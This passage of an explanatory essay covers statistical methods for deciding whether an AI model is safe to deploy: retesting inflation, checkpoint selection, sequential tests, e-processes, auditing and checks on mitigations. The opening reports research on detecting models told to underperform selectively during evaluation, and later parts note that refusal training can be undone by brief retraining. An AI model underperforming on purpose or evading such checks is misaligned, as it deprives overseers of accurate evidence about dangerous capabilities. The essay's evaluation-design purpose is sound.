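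Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested one such statistic on models they had told to be as cautious as possible during an evaluation. Some models received this instruction for every question, and others only for their weakest category of harm or when a trigger phrase appeared. The statistic detected 80 to 100 per cent of the selective cases. When models were cautious throughout, it detected only 18 to 20 per cent under two versions of the instruction and 70 per cent under a third. A model that changes its behaviour uniformly looks like an honest model with a different ability, so detecting the change requires an earlier result for comparison.

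At the threshold used for these results, the statistic also flagged one honest model in ten. If one model in 20 were selectively cautious and the statistic caught 90 per cent of those models, about two thirds of the flagged models would still be honest. A flag is therefore enough reason to investigate a model but not to block its release. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues add that models trained to hide their behaviour may be harder to catch than models that follow an instruction to do so.

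### Too few models

Exam boards can estimate a question's properties from thousands of examinees, but AI evaluators usually have far fewer models and many more questions. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, examined the consequences in 18,000 simulated conditions based on six benchmarks. They included skewed and clustered abilities, since the abilities of AI models don't necessarily follow the bell curve that standard methods assume.

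Of the four estimation methods compared, the classical ones could become impossible to run on large benchmarks. The methods that could handle large benchmarks gave unreliable rankings and estimates of question properties when there were few AI models or the models' abilities did not follow a bell curve.

The number of models can also overstate the evidence, because many are variants of one another. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) uses 1,000 models from a public leaderboard, but they cover only 50 combinations of model family and size. Estimates from about 100 models are still rough. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) estimated each question's discrimination separately in two halves of a pool of 102 models, and the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.61. The paper calls this strong agreement, but choosing questions by these estimates could still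 easily mean picking the wrong ones.

Picking the questions with the highest estimates makes the problem worse, because some of those estimates are high by chance. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted the 2PL to half their models, chose the 25 questions with the highest discrimination, and fitted it again to the other half. On AdvBench, these questions kept only 28 per cent of their discrimination. The figure rose to 68 per cent when the researchers added prior assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards typical values.

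An error of that size can change a decision. If the sharp tasks in the four-task test really have 68 per cent of their estimated discrimination, or 1.36 instead of 2, the odds that the second model is dangerous are about 1 to 6 instead of 1 to 20. The developer would deploy it, although the probability that it is dangerous is 15 per cent and the limit is 9 per cent. Repeating the test would not help, because this is a shared error. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) proposes including the uncertainty about each question in the ability estimate and in the choice of questions, which would at least make the developer's belief less extreme.

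Dangerous-capability tests pose another problem, because a task that no existing model can solve has no finite difficulty estimate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed questions on which all their models got the same result, which is sensible for comparing existing models. But a developer may be most worried about a new model that can do what no earlier one could, and the tasks that would reveal this are the ones whose difficulty can't be estimated from earlier models' results.

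### Which uses survive?

Estimates from a small pool of models are safer for choosing tasks than for scoring them. If a developer picks tasks that seem to be near the cut-off and then counts successes, a wrong estimate makes the test less informative, but the count is still a valid observation. The developer can interpret the count by running the same tasks on models known to be dangerous or acceptable. If the developer instead uses the estimates to calculate a model's ability, any error in them also distorts the developer's belief about the model.

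Item-level models can also reasonably be used to find faulty tasks, provided that a person checks the tasks they flag. Hofmann and colleagues found that many questions with low discrimination had wrong answer keys. Truong and colleagues report that removing the faulty 8.8 per cent of GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 80.9 to 94.6 per cent and moved it from ninth place to second. Removal alone cannot explain this rise, because the score would have reached only 88.7 per cent even if the model had failed every faulty question. The example is therefore better evidence for checking answer keys than for the new ranking.

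Short tests are useful for monitoring a model during training. A mistake at that stage leads to an unnecessary or delayed full evaluation, and the developer will still run the full suite before release. Spagliardi and colleagues recommend item response theory for expensive benchmarks that evaluators will use on many models, and the ordinary full test for small benchmarks or single evaluations. They also warn that the estimated properties of the questions are specific to the models used to estimate them, so developers need to recheck them as models improve.

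Basing a release on a handful of adaptive questions is harder to defend. A developer with a private suite may have run it on only a dozen of its own models, most of them closely related, which is much less data than any of these studies had. The developer can still use Lewis and Sheehan's stopping rule without estimating the properties of each task if it gives tasks in random sets. It then needs only the prior, the three losses, and the distribution of set scores for dangerous models and for acceptable ones.

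## What happens when a model is tested again until it passes?

A developer in the running example that sees a score of 16 may suspect bad luck and run the suite again. Suppose that the model stays the same, that the runs' errors are independent, and that the developer deploys the model as soon as one run comes in at 14 or lower. A dangerous model has an 8 per cent chance of passing on one attempt. With three attempts, its chance of passing at least once is

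1 − (1 − 0.08)³ ≈ 0.22

With ten attempts the chance is 57 per cent, and with no limit on attempts every dangerous model passes in the end.

Retesting helps acceptable models pass too. Allowing three attempts instead of one cuts the share of them that is blocked from 7.3 per cent to less than 0.05 per cent. But a false pass carries ten times the loss of a false block, so the expected loss rises from 0.44 to 1.11, more than twice the 0.50 that the developer would lose by never deploying anything.

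A pass after a failure is also much weaker evidence than a pass at the first attempt. The table assumes even prior odds and uses only the pass or fail results.

| Record | Dangerous models with this record | Acceptable models with this record | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass | 8.0% | 92.7% | 8% |
| fail, pass | 7.4% | 6.7% | 52% |
| fail, fail, pass | 6.8% | 0.5% | 93% |

A threshold gate deploys all three models because it does not count the earlier failures. Retesting would have a smaller effect if the runs shared some of their error, because a retest would then tend to repeat the first result.

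### Retakes in professional exams

Licensing bodies have the same problem with candidates who retake an exam. Millman (1989) discussed how to set passing scores when retakes are allowed. Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025), in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*, explain that retakes increase false passes, and cite earlier work showing inflated error rates when everyone sitting the exam is a repeat candidate. *A Short Note on the Relationship Between Pass Rate and Multiple Attempts* gives formulas for how much retakes raise the pass rate even if nobody's ability changes. *Resitting a high-stakes postgraduate medical examination on multiple occasions* compares this to a game in which a player has to throw a six to start, and eventually throws one without getting any better at throwing dice.

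According to *When another assessment attempt is bad for progress*, the Royal College of Physicians in Britain once set no limit on exam attempts, and in the most extreme case a candidate sat the first part 26 times. A dangerous model given 26 attempts at the gate would have an 89 per cent chance of passing at least once.

The case for allowing retakes is strongest when few candidates are unqualified. *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components* estimated that, in three medical tests, at most 1.8 per cent of students fell below the required standard. Most students who failed were therefore competent, and about 60 to 65 per cent of those who failed would have passed an equivalent test. But about a third of the students below the standard passed each test, so with three independent attempts about 70 per cent of them would pass at least once.

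The prior matters as much in the running example. If only one model in 100 were dangerous, a fail followed by a pass would leave a 1 per cent probability of danger, compared with 52 per cent if half were. Whether a developer can reasonably treat a first failure as bad luck therefore depends on how common it thinks dangerous models are.

Margolis and colleagues describe several ways to limit the inflation. The exam board can use a candidate's average, latest or best score within a set period, or raise the passing score for later attempts. Using the latest score amounts to a threshold gate, and using the best score amounts to testing until the candidate passes. In the running example, a developer that allows three runs could set a stricter cut-off for all of them or add their results together.

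| Rule for three runs | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Deploy if any run scores 14 or less | 1.11 |
| Deploy if any run scores 9 or less | 0.12 |
| Deploy if the three runs total 40 or less | 0.02 |

The cut-offs in the last two rows are the best for those rules. A stricter cut-off prevents most of the damage, but the total works much better because it reflects how badly the other runs went. Using the total also requires more testing, since the developer always has to complete all 300 tasks.

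Margolis and colleagues warn that a higher passing score for later attempts may violate candidates' right to equal treatment. A developer can require higher scores of its own models on later attempts without raising that objection. Health Education England's *Likelihood of examination success relating to exam re sits, timing and frequency* gives three reasons why candidates' scores rise on a resit: familiarity with the material, statistical variation and real improvement. Only statistical variation can raise the score of an unchanged model that keeps no memory of earlier runs.

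### Choosing the best of several checkpoints

A developer can inflate its results in the same way without testing any model twice. During training, developers save snapshots of a model, called checkpoints, and may release the one with the best result. Suppose a developer tests ten checkpoints once each, and all ten are dangerous. The lowest of the ten scores will be about 14 on average, and the chance that at least one checkpoint passes is again 57 per cent.

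In a single-author preprint, *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop*, Yu (2026) measured this effect on models that control simulated robots. An AI agent ran a training campaign with little human involvement. In each round, it tried to improve the robot model, tested the new version on 100 attempts at a set of tasks, and compared its score with that of the champion, the best version so far. Early in the campaign, a version scored 63 per cent and became champion. No later version beat it, although the campaign continued for 27 rounds. When Yu tested the champion over 1,200 attempts, it succeeded only 56.5 per cent of the time.

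Yu calculates that picking the best of 27 results, each based on 100 attempts, overstates the true success rate by 9.8 percentage points on average. Chance alone explains an error this large, because each result has a standard error of about 5 points, and the highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution is on average about two standard errors above the mean.

The remedy is to retest the chosen version on fresh data and use only the new result. In another training run, Yu had two checkpoints with recorded scores of 48 and 53 per cent. On new tests both scored 46 per cent, so the 5-point lead had probably been luck. In the running example, a dangerous checkpoint that the developer chose for its low score would have only the usual 8 per cent chance of passing one fresh run. The developer would have to accept that result rather than move on to the next checkpoint.

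### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

Averaging several runs limits false passes and false fails, but the developer must complete every run even if the answer is clear after 30 tasks. Wald's sequential probability ratio test, the forerunner of the mastery tests used in exams, lets an evaluator check the evidence after each task and still limit both errors. *Sequential Test for Practical Significance* (Shim, 2025) sets out the rule.

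The evaluator first chooses the permitted rate of false blocks, α, and of false passes, β. It then keeps a running total of the evidence, which is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio and starts at zero. In the running example, each solved task adds ln 2, or 0.69, and each failed task subtracts ln(9/8), or 0.12. After each task, the evaluator compares the total with two boundaries:

upper boundary = ln((1 − β)/α)

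lower boundary = ln(β/(1 − α))

If the total reaches the upper boundary, the evaluator stops and concludes that the model is dangerous. If it reaches the lower boundary, the evaluator stops and concludes that the model is acceptable. Otherwise, the evaluator gives the model another task.

If both permitted error rates are 5 per cent, the boundaries are ln 19 and −ln 19, or about 2.94 and −2.94. A model reaches the upper boundary if it solves the first five tasks, and the lower one if it fails the first 25. The evaluator can also express the boundaries as numbers of solved tasks.

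| Tasks so far | Deploy at or below | Continue | Hold at or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 1–7 | 8 |
| 50 | 3 | 4–10 | 11 |
| 75 | 7 | 8–14 | 15 |
| 100 | 10 | 11–18 | 19 |

A model that succeeds on 14 of 100 tasks passes the original gate, but it is in the middle of the range where the evaluator should continue testing.

The average length of the test depends on how fast the total moves. For an acceptable model, each task lowers the total by 0.0367 on average (0.1 × 0.69 − 0.9 × 0.12, using unrounded values). The total ends near −2.94 in 95 per cent of tests and near 2.94 in the rest, so its average final value is about −2.65. Dividing 2.65 by 0.0367 gives an average of about 72 tasks. For a dangerous model, the total rises by 0.0444 per task on average, which gives about 60 tasks. A fixed-length test with the same error rates needs about 133 tasks. In practice, the two averages are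 slightly higher because the total usually goes a little past the boundary.

*Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (2026) credits Wald with showing that the test is optimal for deciding between two exact hypotheses, meaning that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. The saving in observations is of the same order as the 40 per cent that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report for their version.

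Borderline models take longer to test. If a model solves 14.5 per cent of tasks, the total doesn't tend to move either way, so the test lasts about 106 tasks on average, and more than a quarter of such tests run past 133. As Shim explains, Wald proved that the test eventually stops even if neither hypothesis is true, but a developer with a limited budget still has to decide in advance what to do if the test hits a maximum length before reaching a decision.

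Equal error rates are a poor choice for this example. With both at 5 per cent, the expected loss is about 0.28, compared with 0.21 for one ordinary run with the best cut-off. If the developer allows a false-pass rate of 0.5 per cent and a false-block rate of 5 per cent, the test takes about 132 tasks for an acceptable model and 66 for a dangerous one. The average is roughly the length of the original suite, but the expected loss falls to about 0.05. The evaluator uses fewer tasks on obviously dangerous models and more on models that look acceptable, where a mistake would cause the largest loss.

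A sequential test is much worse at measuring a model's success rate than at classifying the model. Shim notes that estimates from tests that stop early exaggerate the effect they measure. If a test stops after a model solves its first five tasks, the observed success rate is 100 per cent, even if the true rate is 20 per cent. A developer that needs to publish the rate should therefore estimate it from a separate run of fixed length.

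### Does stopping at a convenient moment distort the belief?

Adding the logarithm of the prior odds to the running total in Wald's test gives the logarithm of the posterior odds, so the total can be converted into a belief. Can a developer then mislead itself by testing until that belief looks good?

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) answers with the stopping rule principle. A Bayesian posterior depends only on the prior and the probability of the data under each hypothesis, and the reason for stopping changes neither. Suppose a model scores 20, then 19, then 14, and the developer stops because the last score is a pass. The model has solved 53 of 300 tasks, so the odds of danger are about 2,000 to 1, regardless of why the developer stopped. This figure would be wrong if the developer left out the first two scores, or if the model changed during the test, as the paper warns.

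The principle also depends on the prior and the assumed success rates. If the developer chooses them badly, its belief will be wrong whatever the stopping rule. Regulators and other outsiders may reject a prior chosen by the company that wants to deploy the model. A limit on the false pass rate that requires no prior is more useful to them.

### Betting against a hypothesis

An e-process provides such a limit. It tracks the accumulated evidence against a hypothesis, and statisticians often explain it as a gambler's wealth. In the running example, an evaluator trying to show that a model is acceptable starts with one unit of money and bets against the hypothesis that the model is dangerous. Each solved task halves the evaluator's money, and each failed task multiplies it by 1.125. Each multiplier is the probability of that result for an acceptable model divided by its probability for a dangerous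 one.

If the model really is dangerous, the bet is fair. The average multiplier is

0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1.125 = 1

so the evaluator's money neither grows nor shrinks on average. If the model solves more than 20 per cent of tasks, the evaluator loses money on average. If the model is acceptable, it fails more often and the money tends to grow. A large fortune is therefore evidence that the model is acceptable.

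Ville's inequality determines how large the fortune must be. If the hypothesis is true, the probability that the fortune ever reaches 1/α is at most α. Suppose α is 0.05, so the evaluator stops on reaching 20 units. No stopping rule can raise the average outcome of a fair game above the one unit the evaluator started with. If the evaluator reached 20 units with more than 5 per cent of dangerous models, those wins alone would push the average above one.

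The guarantee holds whenever testing stops because the inequality limits the chance that the money ever reaches a given level. The evaluator may therefore check the results after each task, stop early, or add more tasks after a disappointing start. A developer that deploys a model when the money reaches 20 units will deploy at most 5 per cent of dangerous models, however long it tests, whereas it would deploy all of them under the original gate with unlimited retests.

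A belief-based rule has a similar limit in this example. If the developer starts with even odds that a model is dangerous, those odds fall to 1 to 10 when the money reaches 10 units. A developer that keeps testing until the odds are that low will therefore deploy at most 10 per cent of dangerous models.

The evaluator must carry its money over from one run to the next. If it starts again with one unit after each failed attempt, it is again testing until the model passes. Three separate tests, each with a 5 per cent limit, would together let through up to 14 per cent of dangerous models.

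A low fortune may just reflect too little data, so it doesn't prove that the model is dangerous. To support blocking the model, the evaluator needs another e-process that bets against the hypothesis that the model is acceptable. Wald's test uses the same likelihood ratio in both directions, and Shim describes the version that can stop in only one direction as a special case of Wald's test.

E-processes can also produce confidence intervals that remain valid at every step. *CELEUS* (2026) uses them to estimate a language model's score from part of a benchmark. Its procedure is more likely to select questions whose answers seem hardest to predict, and uses a cheaper method to predict the marks for the rest. It then corrects the estimate for errors in these predictions and for the unequal chances of selection. In the paper's experiments, the procedure reached the required precision with 54 to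 62 per cent fewer marked answers than the alternatives.

This saving is mostly in grading, since *CELEUS* runs the model on every question before choosing which answers to grade. It would help a developer that pays biologists to grade answers, but would save much less on cyberattack tasks that take hours to run and seconds to grade.

### Planned looks in clinical trials

Medical researchers faced a version of this problem long before AI evaluators did. A trial may run for years, and it is wrong to continue if the treatment is clearly working or clearly failing. But if researchers check the data often and stop at the first result that meets the usual 5 per cent standard, they will too often approve a useless treatment. In *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, Patra and Jha (2026) simulated trials with no real effect and 100 checks each. Applying the ordinary 5 per cent test at each check wrongly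 found an effect in 37.6 per cent of trials, compared with 2.2 per cent when using an e-process.

Most trials that allow early stopping use a group-sequential design. The researchers plan a small number of analyses in advance and set a threshold stricter than 5 per cent for each, which keeps the chance of a false finding over the whole trial at 5 per cent. In a trial with three analyses, Pocock's 1977 design requires a p-value below about 2.2 per cent each time. O'Brien and Fleming's 1979 design requires about 0.05 per cent at the first analysis, 1.4 per cent at the second and 4.5 per cent at the last. This design makes early stopping rare but leaves the final test almost as powerful as an ordinary one.

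An AI developer's choice between a group-sequential design and an e-process depends on whether it can keep to a plan. If it knows that it will run the suite at most three times, the group-sequential design usually needs less data to detect the same difference, because it has to allow for only three looks. But its usual guarantee fails if the developer adds a fourth look after a bad result at the third. An e-process allows for the extra look, but its error rate in Patra and Jha's simulation was well below the permitted 5 per cent, which suggests how much more cautious this flexibility makes the test.

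### Gates for promoting robot models

Yu also compared sequential rules with simpler gates. In the robotics campaign, the agent needed a rule for deciding when a new version was better than the champion and should replace it, which Yu calls promotion. A false promotion replaces the champion with a version that is no better. Yu simulated 200,000 campaigns for each rule, with noise similar to the real campaign's and up to 1,200 attempts per decision.

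| Rule | False promotions | Chance of detecting an 8-point improvement | Average attempts used to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test, checked repeatedly | 16.1% | not reported | not reported |
| Lead of at least 12 points in one test | 4.9% | 31% | 100 |
| E-process | 0.3% | 61% | 920 |
| Mixture version of Wald's test | 0.7% | 86% | 700 |

The mixture version averages the likelihood ratio over many possible sizes of improvement, so the evaluator needn't guess the size in advance. Both sequential rules made far fewer false promotions than repeated use of an ordinary test, and they found real improvements more often than the 12-point rule did. But they used seven to nine times as many attempts as that rule, and Yu does not report how a fixed test of the same length would have performed.

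The sequential rules did worse when Yu used them to choose among eight real checkpoints. Yu split the ten robot tasks in half, used one half to choose a checkpoint, and tested that checkpoint on the other half.

| Strategy | Success on the other tasks | False promotions per campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Take the last checkpoint | 60.0% | not applicable |
| Take the best observed score | 54.0% | not applicable |
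| E-process gate | 53.9% | 0.067 |
| Gate requiring an 8-point lead | 51.8% | 0.005 |
| Gate requiring a 12-point lead | 50.0% | 0.001 |

Taking the last checkpoint without any testing beat every strategy that used scores. The fewer false promotions a gate made, the worse its final choice was. A gate that never promotes anything makes no false promotions, but it stays with the first checkpoint forever. Yu attributes the poor results mainly to the tasks. The checkpoints that did best on one half of the tasks were not the ones that did best on the other, so more evidence about the first half could not help much.

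The comparison covers a single training run in which the model kept improving, the case that most favors taking the last checkpoint. Yu expects the opposite result in a run whose later checkpoints get worse. A robotics team that misses a promotion loses some performance, whereas a false pass in a decision about dangerous models could release one, so giving up the same statistical power for fewer errors may be worthwhile in that decision.

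Yu's further simulations show that the guarantee also depends on testing both versions under the same starting conditions, which matters more for safety tests. When the versions shared those conditions, an unusually easy set of tests helped them equally, and the e-process kept its false promotions at about 0.3 per cent. When each version had its own source of luck that lasted throughout a test, the rate rose to between 11.8 and 50.5 per cent. Ville's inequality protects an evaluator who checks the results often, but it does not protect against shared error. If a strict grader rejects correct answers throughout a dangerous-capability test, the evidence that the model is safe will grow even though the model is dangerous.

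### Audits that go looking for failures

So far, the evaluator has drawn tasks from a fixed suite. Real auditors often choose each test after seeing the last result and concentrate on areas where the model seems weak. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) developed e-processes for this kind of search. They define a failure mode as a group of inputs that makes up at least some minimum share of all inputs and on which the system's average score is below a required level.

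The auditor tests two hypotheses: first, that the system has no failure mode, and second, that the auditor's own search will find one within a set budget of tests. It bets against the first by choosing groups of inputs that look weak, and if its money reaches 20 units, it can declare that the system has failed. If it rejects the second, the system passes this audit. The auditor limits the chance of a false alarm and the chance of an undeserved pass to 5 per cent each, but only for the failures that its search would find.

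An auditor can stop early to fail a system but not to pass it. Zhou and colleagues prove that no test whose guarantee holds at every moment can usefully declare a pass before the auditor has used its whole budget, because further searching might still turn up a reason to fail the system. By contrast, Wald's test can pass a model early because the evaluator draws comparable tasks from one suite and knows how often a dangerous model would solve them.

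In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues simulated a system that answered difficult science questions but did worse on chemistry. An auditor given the location of this weakness needed only about 15 to 25 observations to prove it. Auditors that had to find it needed more, but still did much better than those that followed a fixed sampling plan. The researchers then audited a real system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. It agreed with human readers 88 per cent of the time overall, but only 58 per cent in its worst category. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without access to the category labels.

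The auditors with fixed plans often passed systems that had a failure mode. Zhou and colleagues point out that these passes were mathematically correct, because the systems had passed those particular audits, but that readers could easily mistake them for evidence of robustness. A pass supports a claim of robustness only if the auditor's search would eventually find any failure mode that exists. For dangerous capabilities, this depends on how capable the testers and their tools are, and a developer cannot establish it by giving a weak auditor more attempts.

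## After a mitigation, has the model changed or only its score?

Wald's test and the e-process both assume that the model stays the same while the evidence builds up. A developer whose model scores 16 in the running example may instead try to make it safer and retest it. Suppose the new score is 14. The threshold gate allows deployment, just as it would if the unchanged model had scored 14 on a rerun. How much the lower score should reassure the developer depends on why it is lower.

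### Four reasons for a lower score

The mitigation may have removed the dangerous ability, or only suppressed it, so that the model no longer shows it in the test but could regain it. It may have fitted the model to the test, for instance by teaching the model to refuse questions worded like those in the suite. Or it may have done nothing, and the second score was lower by chance.

The 2-point fall may well be due to chance, because the standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 5. After a score of 16, the probability that the model is dangerous is 77 per cent. About 8 per cent of dangerous models and 93 per cent of acceptable ones score 14 or less and pass the gate. So if the mitigation did nothing, the model would still have a 28 per cent chance of passing next time, and the mitigation would seem to have worked.

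Whether a mitigation removes or suppresses an ability depends partly on the method. A Frontier Model Forum report on mitigations separates methods that limit a model's knowledge from methods that shape its responses. Developers can limit knowledge by filtering the training data or by unlearning. But a modest amount of further training on a small dataset may reverse unlearning, and a model may also infer the missing knowledge from related facts it retains. Training a model to refuse requests changes its behaviour but leaves the ability in place, and a few dozen harmful examples are sometimes enough to undo the refusal training. A classifier that blocks dangerous requests does not change the model.

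Suppression may be enough when people can only send requests to a hosted model. They cannot retrain it, so the developer mainly needs to know whether they can get round its refusals. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone with the skill and equipment can retrain it, so a suppressed ability may be nearly as dangerous as one the developer never touched.

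### Which further tests tell them apart?

The table shows the score each explanation predicts if the model was dangerous before the mitigation.

| Why the score fell | Same suite again | New tasks | Same suite after brief retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability removed | low | low | low |
| Ability suppressed | low | low | high |
| Model fitted to the test | low | high | high |
| Chance | high | high | high |

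In practice, a mitigation may remove part of an ability and suppress the rest. Rerunning the same evaluation suite is the easiest check, but it only helps rule out chance as the explanation for the change in score.

New tasks can reveal that a model has been fitted to the old ones, but they may be harder or easier than the old ones. A developer that still has the earlier version of the model can run both versions on the new tasks. It can also keep some anchor tasks the same in every edition of the test, as exam boards do to compare candidates who sat different papers. If the score falls on the anchor tasks but not on the new ones, the developer should suspect that the mitigation taught the model to handle familiar tasks.

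Keeping the answers to individual tasks also helps. The single-test statistic used by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues often missed models that were cautious throughout, but they detected more of them by using past results. They gave each model 40 questions and compared its estimated ability with its earlier record, which detected 84 per cent of these cases. Comparing individual answers with earlier ones detected 94 to 97 per cent, including cases in which a different model was answering. They also found 41 pairs of models that a 40-question test could not separate by ability, although the models in a typical pair differed on 1,052 of more than 5,000 questions. An unchanged score is therefore weak evidence that the model is unchanged. These methods can show that something changed, but not whether a dangerous ability is gone.

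To detect suppression, the developer needs to see what the model can do without its safeguards. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that companies should publish results both with and without mitigations. They define a pre-mitigation model as one that refuses nothing. Developers often train a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests at the same time, so they may have to build this version separately.

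The two results together can support decisions that neither supports alone. If the unmitigated model lacks the ability, weak refusals are mostly a warning about the next, more capable model. If it has the ability but the mitigated version refuses reliably, Bowen and colleagues would consider restricted hosted access but not publishing the weights. If it has the ability and the refusals are weak, they would require stronger safeguards before any deployment. Even when the model refuses reliably in testing, the result is only a lower bound on the possible harm, because attackers may find a method that the testers did not try.

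Bowen and colleagues reviewed company reports and found that few gave results from both before and after mitigation. OpenAI's o1 report did. Google reported only post-mitigation tests of dangerous capabilities for Gemini 1.5, although customers could retrain versions of it without restrictions on the training data. Meta described some cybersecurity tests as "without guardrails", but the models still refused requests, so even the supposedly unmitigated scores may have been too low. The models in this review are now old, and OpenAI's tests of Astra did separate capability from safeguards. The problem with Meta's tests could still occur in any evaluation that doesn't report how often the model refused.

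Retraining is a more direct test for suppression. The developer briefly trains a copy of the mitigated model on related material and runs the suite again. A quick return to the old score suggests that the ability was still there. But enough training could teach the ability to a model that never had it, so the developer also needs to retrain a model known to lack it. If the mitigated model reaches the old score much faster than this comparison model, the mitigation probably suppressed the ability. If the mitigated model doesn't regain its old score, that is reassuring only to the extent that the retraining was thorough.

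### Adding a transition step to the belief

A belief-based rule can allow for a mitigation by updating in two steps. The developer first predicts how the mitigation has changed the model, and then weighs the new score. Let *w* be the probability that the mitigation makes a dangerous model acceptable, and *h* the probability that it makes an acceptable model dangerous. The prediction, or transition step, is

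P(dangerous after) = P(dangerous before) × (1 − *w*) + P(acceptable before) × *h*

Suppose that the mitigation works half the time and never does harm, so *w* is 0.5 and *h* is 0. The transition step lowers the probability of danger from 77 to 38 per cent, or odds of about 0.62 to 1. A score of 14 has a likelihood ratio of 0.65, so the odds fall to 0.41 to 1, a probability of 29 per cent. Without a mitigation between the tests, the same two scores would give a probability of 68 per cent. In both cases the gate deploys the model, while a belief-based rule with a limit of about 9 per cent holds it back.

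| Chance that the mitigation works | Danger before the retest | Danger after scoring 14 | Highest second score that justifies deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77% | 68% | 10 |
| 25% | 58% | 47% | 11 |
| 50% | 38% | 29% | 12 |
| 75% | 19% | 13% | 13 |
| 90% | 8% | 5% | 14 |

The gate's cut-off of 14 is right for this model only if the mitigation is very likely to have worked. In the last row, the probability of danger is already below the limit before the retest, so the developer's confidence in the mitigation would be the reason for deploying the model. The developer needs evidence for that confidence, such as results from retraining checks after earlier mitigations of the same kind.

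The transition step also makes old scores much less influential, though they still count. If the model had first scored 20 instead of 16, the probability of danger after it then scored 14 would be 98 per cent without a mitigation and 39 per cent with one that works half the time.

The calculation so far does not account for suppression. Suppose that the mitigation removes the ability from a quarter of dangerous models, suppresses it in another quarter and leaves the other half unchanged. If suppressed models score like acceptable ones, the probability that the model still has the ability after scores of 16 and 14 is 51 per cent instead of 29 per cent. Even a second score of zero would leave this probability at about 31 per cent, because no score on this suite can distinguish a suppressed ability from a removed one.

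A retraining check can show whether a mitigation has changed the model or only its score. If retraining always restores a suppressed ability and never teaches a new one, a score of 10 for the retrained copy lowers the probability from 51 to about 3 per cent. If retraining restores a suppressed ability only half the time, the probability is still about 20 per cent and the developer should hold the model. These success rates are invented, but they illustrate why a developer must estimate how well both its retraining check and its mitigation work.

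### Knowledge tracing

Educational software has long combined evidence from students' answers with a transition step. *Knowledge tracing* (Corbett and Anderson, 1994) introduced Bayesian knowledge tracing, which assumes that a student either knows a skill or does not. Its four parameters are the probabilities that the student knows the skill at the start, guesses correctly without knowing it, slips despite knowing it, and learns it between one question and the next.

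After a correct answer, the software first applies Bayes' rule:

P(knows, given a correct answer) = P(knows) × (1 − slip) / [P(knows) × (1 − slip) + P(doesn't know) × guess]

It then adds the chance that the student has just learned the skill:

P(knows at the next question) = P(knows, given the answer) + P(doesn't know, given the answer) × learn

van de Sande (2013), in *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model*, illustrates this with a 36 per cent starting probability, a 30 per cent guess rate, a 5 per cent slip rate and a 10 per cent learning rate. A correct answer raises the probability that the student knows the skill to 68 per cent, and a wrong one lowers it to 13. However many wrong answers follow, it never falls below about 11 per cent, because the student might always have learned the skill since the last one.

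In the running example, the "skill" is the dangerous ability, the guess rate is 10 per cent and the slip rate is 80 per cent. A successful mitigation makes the model lose the skill, so the developer has to add a probability of forgetting, which the original method lacks. The lower limit on the belief also applies to AI models. If each round of further training has a 10 per cent chance of making an acceptable model dangerous, the probability of danger right after a round is at least 10 per cent, however good the earlier scores were. The developer therefore needs to test the model again before deploying it.

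The original method assumes that students learn as they answer questions. In *Modeling the Learning That Takes Place Between Online Assessments*, Baker, Gowda and Salamin (2018) studied software that gave students lessons between sets of questions, so they applied the transition only after each complete set. This is closer to an AI developer's position, since a mitigation happens between runs and not between tasks. They fitted both versions to data from 70 per cent of 298 students and predicted the answers of the rest. Moving the transition improved the predictions slightly, raising the AUC, which measures how well a model distinguishes correct from wrong answers, from 0.677 to 0.699, where guessing scores 0.5.

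Their results also suggest that estimates of *w* can depend on the order of treatments. Some lessons appeared to teach almost nobody, but the lessons came in a fixed order, so a late lesson may have been able to help only the few students whom earlier ones had not. Similarly, a developer applies a second mitigation mostly to models on which the first one failed. The second may therefore work less often than it would on a fresh set of models, so the developer should not simply reuse the same *w*.

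Different parameters can also produce the same averages. Van de Sande shows that a group of students who start with a 36 per cent chance of knowing a skill and a 30 per cent guess rate can have the same average learning curve as a group with a higher starting chance and a lower guess rate. Individual sequences of correct and wrong answers can distinguish the two cases. A developer that wants to estimate how often its mitigations work should therefore keep the full record for each model, not only average scores before and after.

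### The Kalman filter

Knowledge tracing works with two states, but an ability may also change by degrees. Truong and colleagues describe methods that treat ability as a path over time, including a random walk, in which ability moves up or down by a random amount between observations. The Kalman filter is the standard way to calculate a belief in models of this kind when the changes and errors follow normal distributions. It represents the belief by an estimate and a variance, and it has the same two steps:

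predicted estimate = old estimate + expected change

predicted variance = old variance + variance of the change

new estimate = predicted estimate + *K* × (score − predicted estimate)

The weight *K*, called the gain, is the predicted variance divided by the sum of the predicted variance and the error variance of the score. After the update, the variance shrinks to (1 − *K*) times its predicted value.

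Suppose the first score gives an estimate of 16 with a standard error of 4, and the second score is 14 with the same standard error. If the developer knows that the model has not changed, *K* is 0.5 and the new estimate is 15, the average of the two scores. Now suppose the developer expects the mitigation to have lowered the average score by 5 points, with a standard deviation of 5. The predicted estimate is 11 and the predicted variance is 16 + 25 = 41. *K* is then 41/57, or 0.72, and the new estimate is 13.2.

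If the developer has no idea what the mitigation did, the variance of the change is very large, *K* is close to 1, and the estimate is essentially the latest score. A threshold gate uses only the latest score after every test, whether or not anything has changed. Ignoring earlier scores is reasonable after a complete retraining with unpredictable effects, but it wastes information after a simple rerun.

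The normal distribution is a poor fit for a mitigation that either works completely or fails. The average score should then be near 10 or near 20, but the filter may give most weight to values in between, so the two-state update is better in this case. The filter also tracks the average score rather than the latent capability, so, like a simple cut-off, it cannot detect suppression.

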